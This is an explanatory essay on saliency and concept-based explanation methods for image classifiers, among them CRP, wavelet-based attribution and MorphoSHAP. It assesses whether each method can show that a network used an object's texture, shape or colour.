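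Singla and Feizi had five online workers judge whether each feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Across 232 classes, the majority placed 160 of 1,160 features outside the main object, including the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. Fur and outline would both count as part of the main object, so the final labels do not separate them.

They then tested ordinary networks by adding noise to the highlighted regions. For the class "drake", noise in the regions outside the bird lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the bird lowered it by less than 5%. This is good evidence that the network relied on the bird's surroundings. But adding noise to the bird's body, like covering it with a grey square, could not show whether plumage or outline mattered. Singla and Feizi also warn that their approach may miss signals that have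 no particular location in the image. Their main experiments don't include a network known to rely on texture or object colour.

### A separate map for each internal feature

An ordinary saliency map adds up the contributions of many features at each location. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps them apart. It builds on LRP. If unit j has a share R(j) of the class score, called its relevance, then unit i in the layer below receives

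R(i from j) = (z(i, j) / z(j)) × R(j)

where z(i, j) is the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight connecting it to j, and z(j) is the sum of these products over all the units that feed into j. CRP adds one step. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the one under study, and then continues back to the pixels.

Suppose an image's cat score is 10, with 6 from a fur channel, 3 from an ear channel and 1 from all the others combined. The LRP map adds up to 10 and combines the contributions of all channels. The CRP map for the fur channel adds up to 6 and the one for the ear channel to 3, so a user can see where in the image each channel's evidence is and how much the channel contributed.

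To show the user what the channel responds to, the program searches a set of images for those in which the channel was most relevant to the class, and shows only the parts that the channel used. For one channel of a VGG-16, the 12 image parts with the highest relevance for "dog" all show fur.

The ordinary map for the Northern Flicker highlighted the head but did not show whether colour or shape mattered. CRP produced separate maps for channels that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" and "elongated dots and stripes". The dots on the bird's body contributed the most, so Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the dotted texture was the most relevant feature. They conclude that colour mattered too, because all the example images for the "red spot" channel are red. But they chose the names by their "subjective understanding" of the examples. Recolouring the spot would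 test whether the channel needs red or would respond to any spot of that size.

CRP can also separate features that differ in form but appear in the same place, which an ordinary map cannot do. Achtibat and colleagues studied several channels that respond to buttons and keys. The channels were active in similar parts of each picture, but those for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

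Another channel, which responds to thin white strokes, shows why channels are hard to name. The network uses it to detect watermarks in several classes, but also to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Someone who saw only the watermark examples would give the channel too narrow a name. To check how much the watermark mattered for the class "safe", Achtibat and colleagues switched off the most relevant channels one after another. The network became less confident but still recognised the safe. Switching off a fur channel would similarly test reliance on fur, provided the channel responds to nothing else.

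CRP should distinguish a network that counts fur from one that needs the cat's layout if the two use different channels. In the first network, relevance would go to a fur channel, whose example images might include a dog or a rug. In the second, it would go to a channel whose examples show whole cats. But the examples come from ordinary photographs, in which cats have fur, so a person could easily mislabel the layout channel "fur". Adding silhouettes and scrambled cats to the image set would make the label easier to check.

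Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to use a thick black border around images and another that did not use it. In a user study, people had to decide whether the border had influenced the classifier.

| Explanation | Border mattered and people said so | Border did not matter and people said so |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

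Guessing would give 50%. CRP helped participants the most, although they rated it the least clear. But participants knew which artefact to look for, and because the border surrounds the object, a good ordinary map can also reveal it. The study therefore does not show that people can use CRP to tell an object's texture from its shape.

Other methods look for concepts in directions that combine several channels. One such direction is a concept activation vector. Researchers often find it by training a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for images with a concept, such as stripes, from those for images without it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that these classifiers can be highly accurate while relying heavily on features that tend to occur with the concept. For example, a "fur" vector trained on photographs of cats could partly respond to the outline of a cat.

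Researchers often check concepts by asking whether they make sense to people. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) extracts concepts automatically to show which features a model used as well as where they are. In its survey, people had to find the odd one out among five image crops, four of which shared a concept. They succeeded 61% and 70% of the time for concepts, and 67% and 75% for the finer sub-concepts into which the method divides them, compared with 20% by guessing. The crops clearly have something in common, but four crops of tabby fur also share a colour and a scale, so the test doesn't show which of these properties the model used.

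*ConEx* (2026) comes closer to addressing the naming problem with a study of 58 people. ConEx draws a saliency map for each concept vector, and participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates from the same class. They also described each concept they recognised in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. A useful name requires this agreement, but people can also agree on a wrong name. If a vector responds to a cat's outline and every example shows a furry cat, everyone may agree on "fur".

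Planted cues provide a tougher test. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a classifier, rather than a person, was trained to tell whether an explanation came from a network that depends on a planted cue. It did very well with heatmaps, while concept extraction was consistently the worst method and useful only for images that contained the cue. This only partly supports the defence of ordinary maps, because the classifier also succeeded with heatmaps of images without the cue, in which a person would see no obvious sign that the network depends on it.

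A carefully chosen image can make it easier to identify the feature a model used. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses LRP maps of cue-conflict images to show whether models relied mainly on shape or texture. The model's answer to such an image indicates which cue it followed, and the map shows where the evidence for that answer was. This is evidence of which cue the model prefers when the two conflict, but not of how much it relies on either.

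### Importance by scale as well as place

Fur consists of fine detail and a silhouette is a large, simple form, so an explanation that showed the scale of the important detail might tell them apart. Wavelets, small wave-shaped functions that cover a limited area, make this possible. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as coefficients that each describe the change in brightness at one place and one scale. The inverse transform restores the image exactly.

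A row of eight pixels, with a dark sofa on the left and a bright, striped cat on the right, shows the idea. For each block, the detail is half the difference between the average of its left half and the average of its right half. (Real transforms also include a scaling factor.)

```
Brightness               1    1    1    1    5    3    5    3
Detail, 2-pixel blocks      0         0         1         1
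Detail, 4-pixel blocks           0                   0
Detail, 8-pixel block                    -1.5
```

The stripes appear only in the finest details, and the step from sofa to cat appears only in the coarsest detail. The details and the overall average of 2.5 are enough to rebuild the row.

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, calculate how sensitive the class score is to each coefficient z:

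importance(z) = |∂S(c)/∂z|

This is the plain gradient method applied to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. The same change gives wavelet versions of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) describes an older method that needs no gradients. It masks part of the coefficients, inverts the transform to get an altered image, and runs the model on that image. It repeats this with many masks to estimate how much each part matters.

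In the row of pixels, a model that counts stripes would respond to the two fine details, while a model that looks for a large bright form would respond to the coarse one. The toy models would therefore get different explanations if the arrangement model detected the cat by its brightness. But this separation depends on how well the cat lines up with the blocks. If the cat starts one pixel further left and the stripes continue, the finest details become 0, −2, −1 and −1, so the border also appears at the finest scale, more strongly than the stripes. Fine-scale importance in the middle of a cat's flank suggests that the model used its surface, but along the edge it could come from fur or outline.

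Scale is also a poor guide to whether a model uses the arrangement of features. A model that needed fur in all 12 cat positions would depend on the same fine details as the fur counter, although only the first model uses the cat's layout. Colour is hard to distinguish from shape by scale, because an evenly yellow lemon, like its silhouette, lies mostly at coarse scales. The masking method applies the same mask to the red, green and blue values, so it cannot separate a change in hue from a change in brightness.

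Kasmi and colleagues illustrate their method with an elephant. The trunk and ears mattered at every scale, which the researchers interpret as fine skin texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges. This is more informative than a single heatmap, but the researchers supplied the labels "texture" and "contours" themselves. Scale alone can't confirm those labels, because wrinkles and the rim of an ear can both be fine detail.

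On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an EfficientNet, the method's version of integrated gradients had an insertion area of 0.447 and a deletion area of 0.049, compared with 0.364 and 0.303 for Grad-CAM. These scores show that the method finds coefficients that matter to the network, but not that people interpret them correctly. A more relevant test compared four ResNets. Averaged over 1,000 explanations, the ordinary network relied more on fine scales than the three adversarially trained ones, which matches earlier results from filtering images. This suggests that the method can detect a real difference between networks, although fine detail includes small parts as well as texture.

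Their main experiments do not use networks trained to rely on a known texture or colour. Ali and colleagues designed their bark classifier around texture and colour, so it would be a natural candidate for such an experiment. They point out that their 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid cannot show individual cracks in the bark, but a map of fine scales might.

*Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies the masking method to a network that detects solar panels on roofs in aerial photographs. In one image, the important areas were the panel and a swimming pool. The panel mattered at three scales, but the pool mattered only at the scale of 4 to 8 pixels, or about 0.4 to 0.8 metres on the ground. An ordinary saliency map could have located the pool, but the scale also rules out the pool's overall outline as the cue. The scale does not show whether the network used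 the pool's edge, its tiles or something else of that size.

### Regions with a size and a form

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, give each important region a verbal description, such as "large elongated structure". Their method has four steps:

1. It thresholds a greyscale copy of the image at each brightness level. Every connected bright or dark patch, with its holes filled, becomes a structure. Small structures can lie inside larger ones.
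2. It assigns each structure to one of eight sizes, according to its share of the image.
3. It gives each structure one of six labels: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex.
4. It estimates each structure's Shapley value by replacing different combinations of structures with mid-grey and recording the class score.

The cat grid shows that these descriptions can be wrong about which feature a model used. Suppose the cat is brighter than the sofa and forms a single structure. It fills a third of the image, which puts it in the sixth size class, and its form is probably "complex". Replacing it with grey removes the fur, so the fur counter's score falls from 1 to 0 and the cat gets a Shapley value of 1. The explanation would attribute the score to a large complex structure, although the fur counter ignores form. The arrangement model does depend on the cat's form, but its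 score stays at 1 because grey still differs from the sofa, so the cat gets a value of 0.

The two models get different values, but the descriptions would mislead a reader about both. The method assigns the label from the photograph before it queries the classifier, so "elongated" describes the region rather than the property the classifier used. In a real photograph, the method could pick out individual stripes or hairs as small elongated structures, and high values for many of these would be some evidence that the classifier used texture.

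Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of images with three networks (a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer) and compared it with ten other methods. The table shows the average insertion and deletion areas. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion.

| Images | Insertion, MorphoSHAP | Insertion, best other method | Deletion, MorphoSHAP | Deletion, best other method |
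|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.126 | 0.144 |
| Galaxies | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| Satellite images of land use | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Tissue images | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.144 | 0.139 |

The bird images contain a known shortcut, the background, but it lies outside the bird, and the scores do not show whether anyone could identify the shortcut from the descriptions. None of the five comparisons uses networks known to rely on an object's texture or colour.

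In one study, 43 people saw only the parts of a photograph that an explanation had kept, and guessed the object. They guessed correctly in 89.7% of cases with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. When they saw the explanations side by side, they chose MorphoSHAP as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials. Explanations that leave the object recognisable do better on the guessing task. If a classifier relied on fur, an explanation that kept the whole cat would still score well, because people would recognise the cat by its outline.

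Prabhakaran and colleagues say that MorphoSHAP may be less effective when predictions rest mainly on fine texture, and they plan to work on decompositions that account for texture. The satellite images, where MorphoSHAP had its clearest lead in both scores, may be such a case. It often describes the evidence there as rectangular fields, but Burgert and colleagues found that networks can rely heavily on texture in such images. A rectangular field would also get a high value if the network recognised farmland by the texture of its crops.
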